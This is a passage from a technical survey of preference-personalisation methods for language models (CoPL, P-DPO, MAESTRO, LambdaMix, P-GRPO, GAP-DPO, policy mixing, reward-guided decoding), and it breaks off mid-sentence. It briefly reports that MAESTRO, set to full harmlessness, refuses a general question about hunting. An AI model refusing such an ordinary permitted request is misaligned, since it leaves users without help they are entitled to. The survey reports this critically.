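*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) starts from a graph with a node for every user and every reply. One kind of link joins users to the replies they chose, and another joins them to the replies they rejected. A neural network repeatedly updates each node's vector using the vectors of the nodes linked to that node. A user's choices can therefore affect the vector of another user who has judged none of the same replies. For example, if Ann shares some choices with Cara, and Cara shares others with Bob, then Bob's choices affect Ann's vector.

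The graph can't score a newly written reply, so Choi and colleagues train a language model as the reward model. They adapt it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a large weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two narrow matrices to it. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 33,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. CoPL has one adapter shared by all users and eight others called experts. In each adapted layer, the user's vector selects one expert and sets how strongly it applies.

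To add a new user, CoPL finds users from its training data who chose at least one of the same replies. It averages their vectors, giving more weight to users whose predicted tastes make the new user's choices more probable. These weights resemble EM's membership weights, with each similar user treated as a group of one. Adding a user this way requires no training, and in one four-type test it reached 61.6%, compared with 59.2% for fitting a new vector by gradient descent.

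Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on 10,000 simulated users from UltraFeedback-P, who made 8 choices each in the two-type version and 16 in the four-type version. For unseen users, CoPL with the smaller of two language models scored 63.9% with two user types and 61.6% with four, compared with 62.8% and 55.7% for a global reward model.

The gain with two types is small partly because the types agree on about half of the pairs. On the pairs where they disagree, the global model was right 49.9% of the time and VPL 50.3%. Choi and colleagues report that CoPL came close to a model trained separately for each type on all the labels, and stayed accurate on the agreed pairs. The overall scores limit how far both claims can be true. For seen users, CoPL's total was only two points above the global model's. If CoPL matched the global model on agreed pairs, it was right on only about 54% of contested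 ones. A higher figure on contested pairs would mean that it was less accurate than the global model on agreed ones.

Most of the benefit comes from the graph. With four types, replacing the graph's user vectors with ordinary learned ones lowered accuracy for seen users from 62.6% to 56.8%. Replacing the experts with a single adapter lowered it only to 62.3%. Some experts were never used.

Choi and colleagues also tried using the graph to make up for the lack of data for training separate models. They used it to predict each user's missing choices, with 85% to 90% accuracy on held-out pairs, then trained a separate reward model on the predictions for each of ten users per type. These models scored 58.1% with two user types and 55.3% with four, both below the global model. Choi and colleagues blame errors in the predicted labels.

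Like PReF, CoPL needs different people to judge the same replies. In these tests, each pair of replies had three to six judges on average. With PRISM's original judgements, each participant would be disconnected from the others in the graph, so no information could pass between them.

### How many groups, and who gets lost

A developer should choose K, the number of groups, by accuracy on held-out choices, as with the number of shared functions in LoRe. Each extra group in EM-DPO means another policy to train and store, unless the policies share parameters. An extra head in MiCRo adds little training or storage, but Shen and colleagues found that the router then needs more labelled examples. They suggest removing heads whose predictions are nearly the same.

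Some users' tastes fall between groups, and membership weights describe them badly. Suppose group 1's model gives a certain kind of reply an 80% chance of winning, group 2's gives it 20%, and a user picks it six times out of ten. With equal groups, EM gives this user a weight of 0.94 for group 1 and predicts a 76% chance that they pick it next time, although 60% would fit their record better. The weights are the probabilities that the user belongs to each group, so they can't represent a taste halfway between two groups. LoRe can represent this user exactly, with weights of about 0.65 and 0.35 on the two groups' reward functions. MiCRo's prompt-dependent weights help only if the user agrees with one group on some subjects and with the other group on others.

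Large groups can also absorb small ones. In the earlier example of three choices, the user's weight for group 1 was 0.82 when the groups were equally large. If group 1 has only 10% of users, the weight falls to 0.34. This user's choices then mostly train the other group's policy, and group 1 may shrink further in the next round. Three more choices like the first three would raise the weight to 0.71, so collecting more choices from each person helps protect small groups.

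Even with plenty of choices per person, EM may use an extra group to divide the majority. Suppose 95% of 10,000 choices come from a large group and 5% from a small one. If splitting the large group improves the fit by 0.01 for each of its choices, and separating the small group improves it by 0.15 for each of its choices, the total gains are 95 and 75, so splitting the large group gives the better overall fit.

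None of these experiments included a group that small. Choi and colleagues divided their users evenly between types, and the smallest group in Chidambaram and colleagues' data was 15%. A developer can look for missing groups by checking for users whose held-out choices are improbable under every group's model. If many of them make similar choices, they may need their own model.

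## Train one policy that takes the user's preference as input

EM-DPO trains a separate policy for each group of users. A preference-conditioned policy, written π(y | x, c), is instead a single language model that takes the prompt x and a condition c describing the user's preference.

Such a policy doesn't always need a personal reward model. VPL trains one first, and then a policy that takes z as input, but DPO can skip that step. If π(y | x, c_u) is the best policy for user u, the algebra behind DPO gives

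r(x, y, u) = β ln( π(y | x, c_u) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x, u)

The last term still cancels between the two replies in a pair, so training on the pairs builds each user's reward function into the policy.

The preference input can be a numerical code learned from a user's past choices, so nobody has to name any preferences. It can also be a set of weights on named qualities, such as 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness. Using weights requires a reward model for each quality but no data about individual users.

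### A learned code for each user

Li and colleagues' framework, P-RLHF (personalised RLHF), adds a user model that turns a user's identifier into a few soft tokens. A language model represents each ordinary token, a word or part of one, as a vector. A soft token is a vector of the same length, but training can set it to any values, so it needn't correspond to a word. P-RLHF places the soft tokens before the prompt, along with any text that describes the user.

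In the individualised version, a user's code is a generic code plus a personal offset. If each code is ten soft tokens of 4,096 numbers, 1,500 users require about 61 million numbers. In the cluster-based version, each code is a weighted sum of K shared codes, and with K = 10 the total drops to about 425,000. LoRe also uses weighted sums, but of scores rather than inputs to the language model. Because a language model isn't linear, an equal mixture of two codes may not produce replies halfway between two tastes.

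P-DPO trains the user model and the language model together. For a pair from user u, let d(c) be the chosen reply's score minus the rejected one's, using the formula above with c as the policy's condition. The loss is then

−α ln σ(d(c_u)) − (1 − α) ln σ(d(c_0))

where c_0 is the generic code, which serves unknown users as e_0 does in the user-embedding reward model. Suppose two equally large groups disagree about a pair. If d is 2 with each user's own code and 0 with the generic one, the loss at α = 0.5 is 0.41, compared with 0.69 for a policy that can't tell the groups apart.

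If an unknown user supplies a description, the policy receives the generic code plus that text. A developer could also fit new soft tokens to the user's choices, but this requires a forward and backward pass through the whole language model for every pair. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) avoids this with a second network that takes a few of the user's choices as input and outputs multipliers for the policy's parameters. Like VPL's encoder, this network needs no fitting for a new user.

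### What P-DPO achieved

Li and colleagues first tested P-DPO on their summary-length version of Reddit TL;DR. The policy wrote long summaries when given the codes of the seven annotators who prefer them, and empty ones when given the codes of the three who prefer shorter summaries. Li and colleagues consider this ideal behaviour, because a reward that always favours the shorter text is highest for an empty one. The result shows that the codes work, since the training data contained no empty summaries. But a real reader who picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary, and nothing in the training pairs indicated a minimum length.

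The next test used six simulated users, each of whom wanted replies that were written for experts, written for beginners, concise, informative, friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and judged the results on 50 new instructions. On average, P-DPO won 91% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and 70% of comparisons with the original model given a prompt stating the user's preference. Its win rates were lowest for the user who wanted informative replies, at 63% and 48%. Ordinary DPO is a weak baseline here because the users' preferences come in opposite pairs.

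On PRISM, both P-DPO and ordinary DPO received the participants' descriptions of themselves, so P-DPO's only extra information was the codes. Its versions won 62% to 66% of comparisons, with GPT-4o playing the part of each participant. Ties inflate these figures because they count as wins for both sides, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. The sample was also small, with 76 replies for 20 people, ten of whom were unseen and so had only the generic code. A version without the descriptions won 51% on this sample and 65% on a larger one with 70 people, which suggests that results from the small sample are unreliable.

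### Training over many sets of weights

With explicit weights w, the reward is w · R(x, y), where R lists the scores for the named qualities. The obvious approach is to train a new policy for every w. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, needed 102 GPU-hours to do this for 11 settings of two weights. A conditioned policy covers them all in one run by maximising

average, over weights w drawn from a distribution p, of w · R(x, y), with y written by π(· | x, w)

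At each step, training draws a prompt and a set of preference weights, and the policy writes a reply with both as input. The same weights determine the reply's reward, so the policy does well only if it learns to follow them. Training also applies the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is an early method that avoids reinforcement learning. It scores existing replies with several reward models, then fine-tunes the model to produce each reply from its prompt with the scores added. Few of these replies score high on every reward model, so the method then prompts the model for high-scoring replies, discards the weak ones, and trains on the rest.

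To generate text, Rewards-in-Context converts the user's weights into target scores. If there are N qualities, any quality with a weight of at least 1/N gets the highest score in the training data as its target. Below 1/N, the target falls linearly with the weight, reaching the lowest score at a weight of zero. If two scores both range from −2 to 2 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the targets are 2 and −0.4. Yang and colleagues report that the method uses about 10% of the GPU-hours of separate reinforcement learning runs. But when Lee and colleagues scored the replies with reward models not used in training, its results fell sharply, apparently because it had learned the quirks of its own reward models.

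*Conditional Language Policy*, also from 2024, trains on the weighted reward itself. The system can take the weights in the prompt or use them to combine sets of trained parameters. Newer methods still differ in which approach they use.

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, puts the preference in the prompt, with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question. They focus mainly on p, the distribution from which the weights are drawn. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it produced a policy that covered only a narrow range of trade-offs, and drawing mostly extreme weights widened that range. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, who train a prompt-conditioned policy with DPO on newly generated replies, had to tune the distribution for each task.

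During training, MAESTRO adjusts p to draw the weights that currently earn the policy the lowest reward more often. However, a reward can also be low because two qualities conflict, rather than because the policy has had too little training on that mixture. MAESTRO took 9 GPU-hours to train, about a tenth of the time for the 11 separate policies, and matched or beat them. It also learned to follow weights for qualities it hadn't been trained on. When Lee and colleagues trained it on one pair of qualities and tested it on another, its replies covered four to five times the range of the base model's replies to the same instructions.

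Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, put the weights into the model's parameters instead. Their method, LambdaMix, trains one LoRA adapter per quality:

W(w) = W₀ + s · (w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂)

Here W₀ is a frozen matrix of the language model, each product BA is an adapter, and s is a constant. The weights that mix the adapters also weight the rewards. In an ablation, varying the mixture and the reward together gave a wider range of replies than varying only one.

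*One Model for All* (2026) defines controllability as how systematically a model changes its behaviour when the user's stated preferences change. Karouzos and Aletras measured this by moving the preference weights from one extreme to the other in 11 settings. With Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's average helpfulness and harmlessness scores varied by 1.93 and 1.98, compared with 0.30 and 0.38 for a policy with the weights in its prompt. That policy's scores also moved the wrong way five times as the weights changed, compared with once for LambdaMix.

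This seems to conflict with MAESTRO's success. Karouzos and Aletras did not test MAESTRO, and the two studies use different base models and training algorithms, so it is unclear whether prompts are a poor way to give the model preference weights or whether that baseline needed better training.

### Why people find weights hard to state

Li and colleagues point out that nobody can list every quality that matters to users, and a quality missing from the list can't be given a weight. Even with a complete list, a user would have to know how the weights affect the replies. If helpfulness scores typically vary by 2 points between replies and harmlessness scores by 0.5, equal weights give helpfulness four times the influence. LambdaMix puts the scores on a common scale within each group of replies, which improved its results. But the scale depends on the replies in the group, so a 50% weight on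 helpfulness can mean a different trade-off against harmlessness from one group to the next.

An example from Lee and colleagues shows how hard it can be to predict a reply from the weights. When the weights are equal and a user asks which animals one can hunt for fun, MAESTRO lists some and adds a reminder to check local laws. At 100% harmlessness, it refuses to answer. Someone who chose that setting to avoid dangerous advice probably didn't expect it to block a general question about hunting.

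Both studies tested a grid of weights and left open how a user would choose among them. Since reward models for the named qualities already exist, a developer could fit the weights to a few of the user's preference pairs, as LoRe does, and pass those weights to the policy. The user wouldn't have to set any numbers, but the system could still learn only how much the user values the listed qualities.

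### Normalising rewards by preference group

LambdaMix uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. GRPO samples several replies to a prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the batch) / standard deviation of the batch

Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) argues that this favours the dominant taste when some users are harder to please than others. Its method, P-GRPO, compares each reply's reward with all earlier rewards from the same preference group.

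Suppose replies for majority users usually earn 0.8 and replies for minority users 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A batch contains three majority replies and one minority reply:

| Reply written for | Reward | Advantage within the batch | Advantage within the preference group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority user | 0.7 | 0 | −1 |
| Majority user | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Majority user | 0.9 | 0.93 | 1 |
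| Minority user | 0.4 | −1.39 | 1 |

The minority reply is better than usual for its user, but normalising within the batch discourages it. P-GRPO encourages it as strongly as it does the best majority reply. The method stores only a count, an average and a measure of spread for each group, so it adds almost no overhead.

The example requires a batch that mixes users. In the algorithm as printed, all the replies in a batch answer one prompt for one preference, so ordinary GRPO already subtracts a suitable average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a constant difference between groups cancels in this case. They argue that a difference in sensitivity remains, because noise makes up more of the advantage when a group's rewards respond only weakly to quality. But P-GRPO can't fix that, because dividing by a different standard deviation scales signal and noise equally.

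P-GRPO's gains may have another source, the way it scales advantages. When all the replies to a prompt score nearly the same, ordinary GRPO divides by the tiny spread in their scores and turns trivial differences into large advantages. P-GRPO avoids this by dividing by the group's long-run spread.

The gains are modest. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, Qwen3-8B had to pick the next film a user watched from four candidates. It was right 65.8% of the time with P-GRPO and 63.8% with GRPO. Wang and colleagues also had models write reviews and music descriptions, and scored them with ROUGE-1, which counts the words shared with a reference text. With Qwen3-8B, P-GRPO raised the score from 0.608 to 0.627 for simulated music reviewers, from 0.608 to 0.614 for Goodreads book reviews, and from 0.434 to 0.465 for music descriptions. ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account, fell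 slightly in three of six comparisons across two models.

Assigning MovieLens users to ten groups at random removed the gain, and putting them all in a single group worked worse than using ten groups based on age, gender and occupation. The Goodreads groups were based on the star rating of each review, so neither set of groups was based directly on how people wanted a model to write.

### Choosing pairs that help the user

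Some users provide no preference pairs, only texts they have written. A developer can still use DPO by generating several replies and deciding which to treat as chosen and which as rejected. Many methods pair the replies with the highest and lowest implicit rewards, the DPO scores assigned by the policy. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong.

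Let q be a reply's real value to the user. The gradient of the average q is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that its replies improve for that user. A DPO step moves towards the chosen reply and away from the rejected one, whatever their values. Jin and colleagues estimate how much the step improves the average value as roughly proportional to

σ(−z) · (q_chosen − q_rejected)

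where z is the chosen reply's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, multiplied by β. If the reply labelled "chosen" is worth less to the user, the estimate is negative. The DPO loss then falls while the user's replies get worse. Jin and colleagues call this personalisation divergence.

To fix this, GAP-DPO computes the expression for every pair of candidates and trains on the pair with the largest result. Suppose replies A, B and C have values of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20. The policy correctly ranks A above C, with z = 2, but wrongly ranks B above A, so z = −1 for A over B. The pair A and C has the larger gap in value, but its result is only 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.030. The result for A and B is 0.73 × 0.05 = 0.037, so GAP-DPO trains on that pair and corrects the mistake.

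The formula assumes that the gradients of the two replies' log-probabilities are about the same size and nearly unrelated. The first assumption is doubtful when one reply is much longer, since a longer text usually has a larger gradient.

Jin and colleagues tested GAP-DPO with Llama 2 7B on the writing of 50 users per task. Ordinary DPO, with the user's own text as the chosen reply and a sample from the base model as the rejected one, made the results worse, lowering ROUGE-1 on paper abstracts from 0.367 to 0.249. GAP-DPO scored 0.448 on the same task, compared with 0.417 for the best competing method. Across four tasks, GAP-DPO beat the best competitor by 7% to 17%. The average gain is 11% when calculated from the published scores, but 13.1% according to the paper's text.

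However, these gains have a simple explanation, which is that GAP-DPO selects its training pairs by nearly the same measure it is later evaluated on. In these experiments, the value q is a reply's ROUGE score against what the user actually wrote. Most of the benefit also comes from using q at all, since a version that drops σ(−z) and picks the pair with the largest gap in q scored almost as well on three of the four tasks. The lesson for developers is to check that "chosen" replies are better for the user. That requires a good measure of value, which doesn't exist for most requests.

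### Costs compared with a personal reward model

A conditioned policy takes little compute to run. It generates one reply per prompt, with at most a few extra tokens in the input or a different mixture of adapters. A system that uses a personal reward model to pick the best of 16 replies has to generate and score all 16.

Changing what the policy can respond to takes more work. If users start to care about a quality that training didn't cover, LambdaMix needs another adapter and more reinforcement learning, and P-DPO needs new pairs and further training of the language model. MAESTRO's success on an unfamiliar pair of qualities suggests that new instructions may sometimes be enough. With LoRe, a developer can retrain one linear layer on stored vectors without changing the policy.

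A conditioned policy also has no separate score to inspect. A developer can recover an implicit score from P-DPO by comparing the policy's probability for a reply with the reference model's. But this score comes from the policy that wrote the reply, so it can't independently check it. Because the score omits Z(x, u), it also can't be meaningfully compared across prompts or users. A personal reward model can score replies from any source. If Li and colleagues had trained one on the altered summaries, they could have given it an empty text and seen the problem before training a policy. To find such a problem with P-DPO, a developer has to generate text with many users' codes and read it.

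## Combine models at run time

A conditioned policy needs another round of training to learn a new preference. A developer can often avoid this by combining existing models, without retraining them, as they generate text. The developer may combine several policies, each trained for one preference, or use a reward model to steer a single policy.

### Adding rewards means multiplying policies

Under the penalised objective of RLHF, the best policy for a reward r_i is

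π_i(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_i(x, y) / β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its sum over all replies. Now suppose a user's reward is a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, and the weights add up to 1. The best policy for this user is proportional to

π_ref · exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / β)

Because the weights add up to 1, π_ref is the same as π_ref^w₁ · π_ref^w₂. Pairing each of these factors with its own reward gives

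[π_ref · exp(r₁/β)]^w₁ · [π_ref · exp(r₂/β)]^w₂ ∝ π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂

So the best policy for a mixture of rewards is the weighted product of the policies trained on each reward, and it needs no further training. The same steps work for any number of rewards. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) proves this result and builds a method on it. The result also explains why the policy-only version of LoRe arrives at a weighted geometric mean.

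For example, suppose one policy gives replies A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the product is √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.42 for A and √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.28 for B, or 0.6 and 0.4 after normalising. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.55 and 0.45. The difference is much larger when one policy gives a reply a probability near zero. If the second policy gives A a probability of 0.001, the average for A is still 0.45, but the normalised product is only 0.09.

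The derivation holds only if every policy was trained from the same reference model with the same β. If one policy was trained with half the β of the others, its reward counts double in the product. The weights need not sum to 1, as long as the reference model's exponent makes up the difference. For instance, with two weights of 0.25, the product includes π_ref^0.5 and stays closer to the reference model.

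### Why mixing token by token is only approximate

The product is exact for whole replies, but a language model writes one token at a time and can't list every possible reply. Systems instead multiply the policies' next-token probabilities and normalise at each step, which gives a different distribution over replies.

Suppose two policies each start their replies with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. After "Yes", there is only one continuation. After "No", there are two, and one policy gives the first a 90% probability while the other gives it 10%. Taking the geometric mean of the policies' probabilities for each whole reply, then normalising, makes "Yes" the opening 62.5% of the time, because the policies agree on what follows it. Doing the same token by token leaves "Yes" at 50%, because the policies give the first token the same probabilities.

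Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, give the exact rule for a single token:

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

Here s is the text so far and a is the next token. Q(s, a) is the token's own reward plus V of the text that results, and V(s) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(Q(s, a)/β) over the reference model's next tokens. Because of the logarithm and the exponentials, mixing rewards does not mix their V's in the same proportions. The V of a mixed reward is never higher than the same mixture of the separate V's, and it is lower wherever the policies disagree about what should come next. Token-by-token mixing therefore too often chooses openings that lead to disagreement. The mixing rule is exact at the last token, because nothing follows it.

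### Merging parameters

The earliest of these methods, *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), averages the models' parameters instead of multiplying their probabilities. It fine-tunes six copies of Tulu, a 7-billion-parameter model, one for each of six preferences: replies for schoolchildren or for experts, concise or informative replies, and friendly or unfriendly ones. For a user who wants one preference from each pair, it takes a weighted average of the parameters of the three matching copies.

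Combining models at run time reduces the number of policies that need training. Three either-or choices give eight combinations, which six policies can cover, one for each option. Ten choices would give 1,024 combinations but need only 20 policies.

Averaging models' parameters isn't guaranteed to average their behaviour, because a language model isn't linear in its parameters. But if fine-tuning changed the parameters only slightly, the effect on each token's log-probability is close to linear, up to a constant that normalising removes. Averaging the parameters then averages the log-probabilities, which is the same as multiplying the policies token by token. Merging should therefore work worse the further the policies have moved apart.

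Jang and colleagues compared the merged models with a single policy that was trained on all eight combinations and received the preferences in its prompt. The merged models won 53% of comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge, but only 44% when crowdworkers were. The merged models beat the original model with the preferences in its prompt in 55% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and 62.5% of those judged by crowdworkers.

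### A controller that sets the mixture at each token

A merged model uses the same mixture for every word. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations*, argue that this can wash out a quality such as humour, which may depend on a few words in the right places. They leave the policies separate and train a small controller, with 160 million parameters, to decide how much each one counts at each token. The controller reads the request, the reply so far and the user's preferences, and outputs weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. The system then samples the next token from

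w₁ · π₁(next token) + … + w_n · π_n(next token)

This is an average, not a product, so it isn't the best policy for any weighted sum of rewards. The controller can partly compensate by changing the weights during generation. Reinforcement learning trains the controller to raise the reply's chance of beating a reference reply, averaged across the user's preferences.

An average also makes a token likely if just one heavily weighted policy gives it a high probability. If one of the policies is meant to prevent harmful replies, a product is safer, because a near-zero probability from that policy is enough to make a token rare.

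The controller needs only the policies' output probabilities, so it can work with models whose parameters are secret, as long as they share a vocabulary. It was tested on the same 50 prompts and eight combinations that Jang and colleagues used, with GPT-4 as the only judge, and had a higher average win rate than the other methods tested, including parameter merging.

### Choosing the weights for everyone, or for one user

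The product formula doesn't specify how to choose the weights. In *MPO* (Mixing Preference Optimization), Wang and colleagues choose them to produce one policy for everybody that does as well as possible on whichever preference it serves worst. Shirali and colleagues object to such rules because choices don't reveal where each person's reward scale starts. Wang and colleagues deal with this by replacing each reward with β ln(π_k / π_ref), which doesn't change when a constant is added to the reward. Their objective then amounts to minimising the policy's largest KL divergence from any of the specialised policies. In the earlier example with replies A and B, the weights are 0.48 and 0.52, and the mixture writes A 58% of the time.

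The method estimates these weights from replies sampled from the reference model, without reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues combined helpful, harmless and humorous versions of Qwen 2.5-7B at β = 0.5, the mixture's lowest win rate against the reference model was 53.1%, compared with 50.0% for merged parameters with equal weights and 46.1% for reinforcement learning on the lowest reward. At β = 0.1, where the specialised policies move further from the reference model, the mixture's lowest win rate was still the highest of the three, but it was 46.3%, meaning that its replies were less helpful than the reference model's.

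If the user supplies the weights, they don't need to be estimated. Spectral Souping, by Chow and colleagues, instead learns them from the user's preference pairs. Each base policy has an implicit DPO score for a reply, and the method treats these scores as shared reward functions. Fitting a new user's weights is then a logistic regression, as in PReF, and the weights can be negative. The fitted weights are used directly in the product of policies, so the same few weights both predict the user's choices and steer the text.

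Chow and colleagues tested this on 15 simulated users, five for each of three tasks:

| Task | Base policies | Share of a tailored policy's performance | Number of base policies below which performance dropped sharply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing between general replies | 30 | 83% | 7 |
| Writing prompts for an image generator | 32 | 88% | 5 |
| Coaching people about sleep | 15 | 72% | 13 |

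The tailored policy is trained with RLHF for that user alone. These percentages may overstate what the method achieves, because an unadapted model would presumably also achieve part of a tailored policy's performance. Spectral Souping did beat parameter merging on all three tasks, even after Chow and colleagues tuned the merging weights. The sleep coaching result is the most informative about new users. Its base policies represented high, medium and low levels of five personality traits, while the test users judged coaching tone, understanding of the user and the quality of the advice. The method needed nearly all the base policies for this task, and its gap to a tailored policy was still the largest of the three.

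The theory behind the method limits how much worse it can perform than a tailored policy. It assumes every reward is a linear function of the language model's internal features. One part of the bound disappears if the base policies are varied enough to represent the user's Q, but Chow and colleagues acknowledge that other parts remain.

They also describe a way to sample that takes less computation, which draws a token from the reference model and then accepts or rejects it. Their printed formula for the acceptance limit seems wrong. The limit should be the largest ratio of the mixture's probability to the reference model's, but theirs is a geometric mean of the ratios. If the reference model gives two tokens 0.5 each and the mixture should give them 0.9 and 0.1, the printed limit produces 0.75 and 0.25, so the text is less personalised than intended.

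The methods differ in what they need and in what an extra preference costs:

| Method | What it requires | To add a preference | To write each token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalized Soups | Policies fine-tuned from one model, with access to their parameters | Train one policy | Run one merged model |
| Token-level controller | Policies that share a vocabulary and reveal their output probabilities | Train a policy and a reward model, then retrain the controller | Run each policy the user needs, plus the controller |
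| MPO | Policies trained from the same reference model with the same β | Train one policy, and estimate the weights again unless the user sets them | Run every policy with a weight above zero |
| Spectral Souping | As for MPO, plus some of the user's preference pairs | Train one policy and refit the users' weights | Run every base policy, unless they share most of their layers |

Personalized Soups needs the least memory and computation to run. The other methods need more of both as preferences accumulate. For a service with many users, this growth matters more than the computation needed for training, which happens only once.

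### Picking the best of N replies

With a personal reward model, a single policy is enough. In the simplest approach, best-of-N, the policy writes N replies and the system returns the one that the user's reward model scores highest. If 5% of a policy's replies would suit the user, a sample of 16 contains at least one such reply 56% of the time, and a sample of 64 does 96% of the time. The reward model also scores complete replies, which is what it was trained to do.

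But it has to recognise the right reply, and a larger sample also contains more replies that it overrates. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, measured how much this matters. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 64 candidates for each request in nine datasets, which covered headlines, paper titles, tweets, long answers and explanations of recommendations. The prompt included some of the user's history or a profile. They scored each candidate by its ROUGE-L against a reference text specific to that user.

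Always choosing the candidate with the best ROUGE-L gives the largest possible gain over a single reply. The best of four general reward models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, captured 23% of that gain on one dataset and less than 12% on the other eight. On long answers, its pick was no better than a single sample. On paper titles, one reward model's picks got steadily worse as the number of candidates grew.

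Ma and colleagues replaced the reward model with a ranking network of 2.8 million parameters. They call the model factorised because it separates understanding the text from scoring it. The ranker reuses the language model's internal states at the end of the request, the user's profile and the candidate response, and computes a score from all three. It is trained on candidates labelled with their ROUGE-L scores, so it doesn't need preference pairs.

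With 64 candidates, the ranker beat every general reward model on all nine datasets, scoring 0.010 to 0.048 higher in ROUGE-L than the best of them. The candidates it chose also had the best BLEU scores, although BLEU, like ROUGE-L, measures shared wording. The advantage probably comes mainly from the training data, since the general reward models had never learned to predict ROUGE-L. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned one of those models on the same kind of labels, it beat the ranker on every dataset. A 30-million-parameter ranker achieved between 45% and 94% of the fine-tuned model's gain.

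The small ranker's clear advantage is speed. It scored 64 candidates in 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for an average general reward model. The 0.1-millisecond figure assumes that the system saves its internal states while generating the candidates. The published version recomputes them, which adds 0.13 seconds and makes the ranker about 18 times faster than the reward model.

The ranker may capture little about individual users. On the three recommendation datasets, Ma and colleagues also trained VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe to choose among the candidates, using preference pairs built from up to eight of each user's past interactions. The ranker did about as well as VPL and better than the other three. When they then gave each user somebody else's fitted parameters or profile, ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.0008 for any trained method, including the ranker. Ma and colleagues attribute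 this to the candidates already being personalised, because the user's profile was in the prompt when the language model wrote them. The selectors seem to have learned what reference texts look like in general, which improves the replies but doesn't require any information about the user.

### Steering while the text is being written

Best-of-N pays for N replies and delivers one. Reward-guided decoding writes a single reply and uses the reward to choose its tokens. At each step, it gives a candidate token v the score

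log π(v | text so far) + λ · r(text so far, followed by v)

and then picks the token with the highest score or samples in proportion to the exponential of the scores. This is the formula for the best policy again, with logarithms taken and λ = 1/β. For example, if the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward is 1 point higher for the second, then at λ = 1 the second token's probability rises to 64%.

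A reward model trained only on complete replies may be unreliable when it scores unfinished ones. Suppose a user likes answers that end with a short summary. Halfway through an answer, no next token produces a summary, so the reward model may give every option a low score, and the differences between the scores may be meaningless. The system instead needs to score each option by Q, which depends on the complete replies that the token can lead to.

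*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier ways of handling this. One, used by the method ARGS, is to score the fragment anyway and accept the errors. The other is to finish the reply for every candidate token and score the completed replies. With ten candidates at each step of a 200-token reply, this means generating about 200,000 tokens.

GenARM changes the reward model instead. It makes the reward the log-probability of the reply under a second language model, π_r, so the reward splits into one term per token:

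r(x, y) = sum over t of log π_r(token t | x, earlier tokens)

Training uses ordinary preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss, without labels for individual tokens. Each token's score still depends on what can follow it, because π_r's probabilities for the next token must add up to 1. In an ideally trained model, a token's probability is the total exp(reward) of the complete replies that continue with that token, divided by the total for all replies still possible. A token that leads to good replies therefore scores well even if the partial reply looks unremarkable.

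To write the reply, the system samples from

π(next token) · π_r(next token)^(1/β)

after normalising. Each step takes one pass through each model. Xu and colleagues report that GenARM beat earlier methods of guided decoding and matched DPO, and that a reward model with 7 billion parameters could guide a policy with 70 billion. They also prove that restricting rewards to log-probabilities loses nothing, since every reward function has an equivalent of this form. That proof is about whole replies. Sampling from the formula above still normalises at every token, so it has the same kind of error as mixing policies token by token.

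GenARM handles several preferences by training a reward model for each and raising that model's probabilities to the power of the user's weight for that preference. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out that all these reward models have to run at every token, and that models trained separately may conflict when combined. They instead train one reward model on all the preferences, with adapters that change according to the user's weights. With ten preferences, the system then runs one reward model instead of ten alongside the policy. However, adding an eleventh preference means retraining the shared model, whereas GenARM needs only one new reward model.

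Most of the personal reward models described so far, including LoRe, learn from complete replies. Using them for guided decoding therefore carries the same risk as ARGS. This may be one reason ranking accuracy predicts policy accuracy so poorly.

Ma and colleagues' attempt to guide decoding with their ranker shows that other effects can easily be mistaken for successful steering. When the language model was unsure of the next token, they adjusted its probabilities in the direction that would raise the ranker's score. On most tasks, the results were about as good as picking the best of two to four candidates. But making the adjustment ten times stronger changed ROUGE-L by less than 0.005 on every dataset, and so did raising the threshold for adjustment until adjustments were rare. Most of the gain probably arose because the guided replies always used the most probable token after any adjustment,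 while the best-of-N candidates were random samples.

### Steering without a reward model

Some methods get the steering signal from the language model itself. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, run the model twice at each token, once with an instruction such as "be creative" and once without it. Tokens that the instruction makes more likely get a further boost, which the method increases over several rounds of calculation. The result is again a product of policies, but with a negative exponent on the model that has no instruction:

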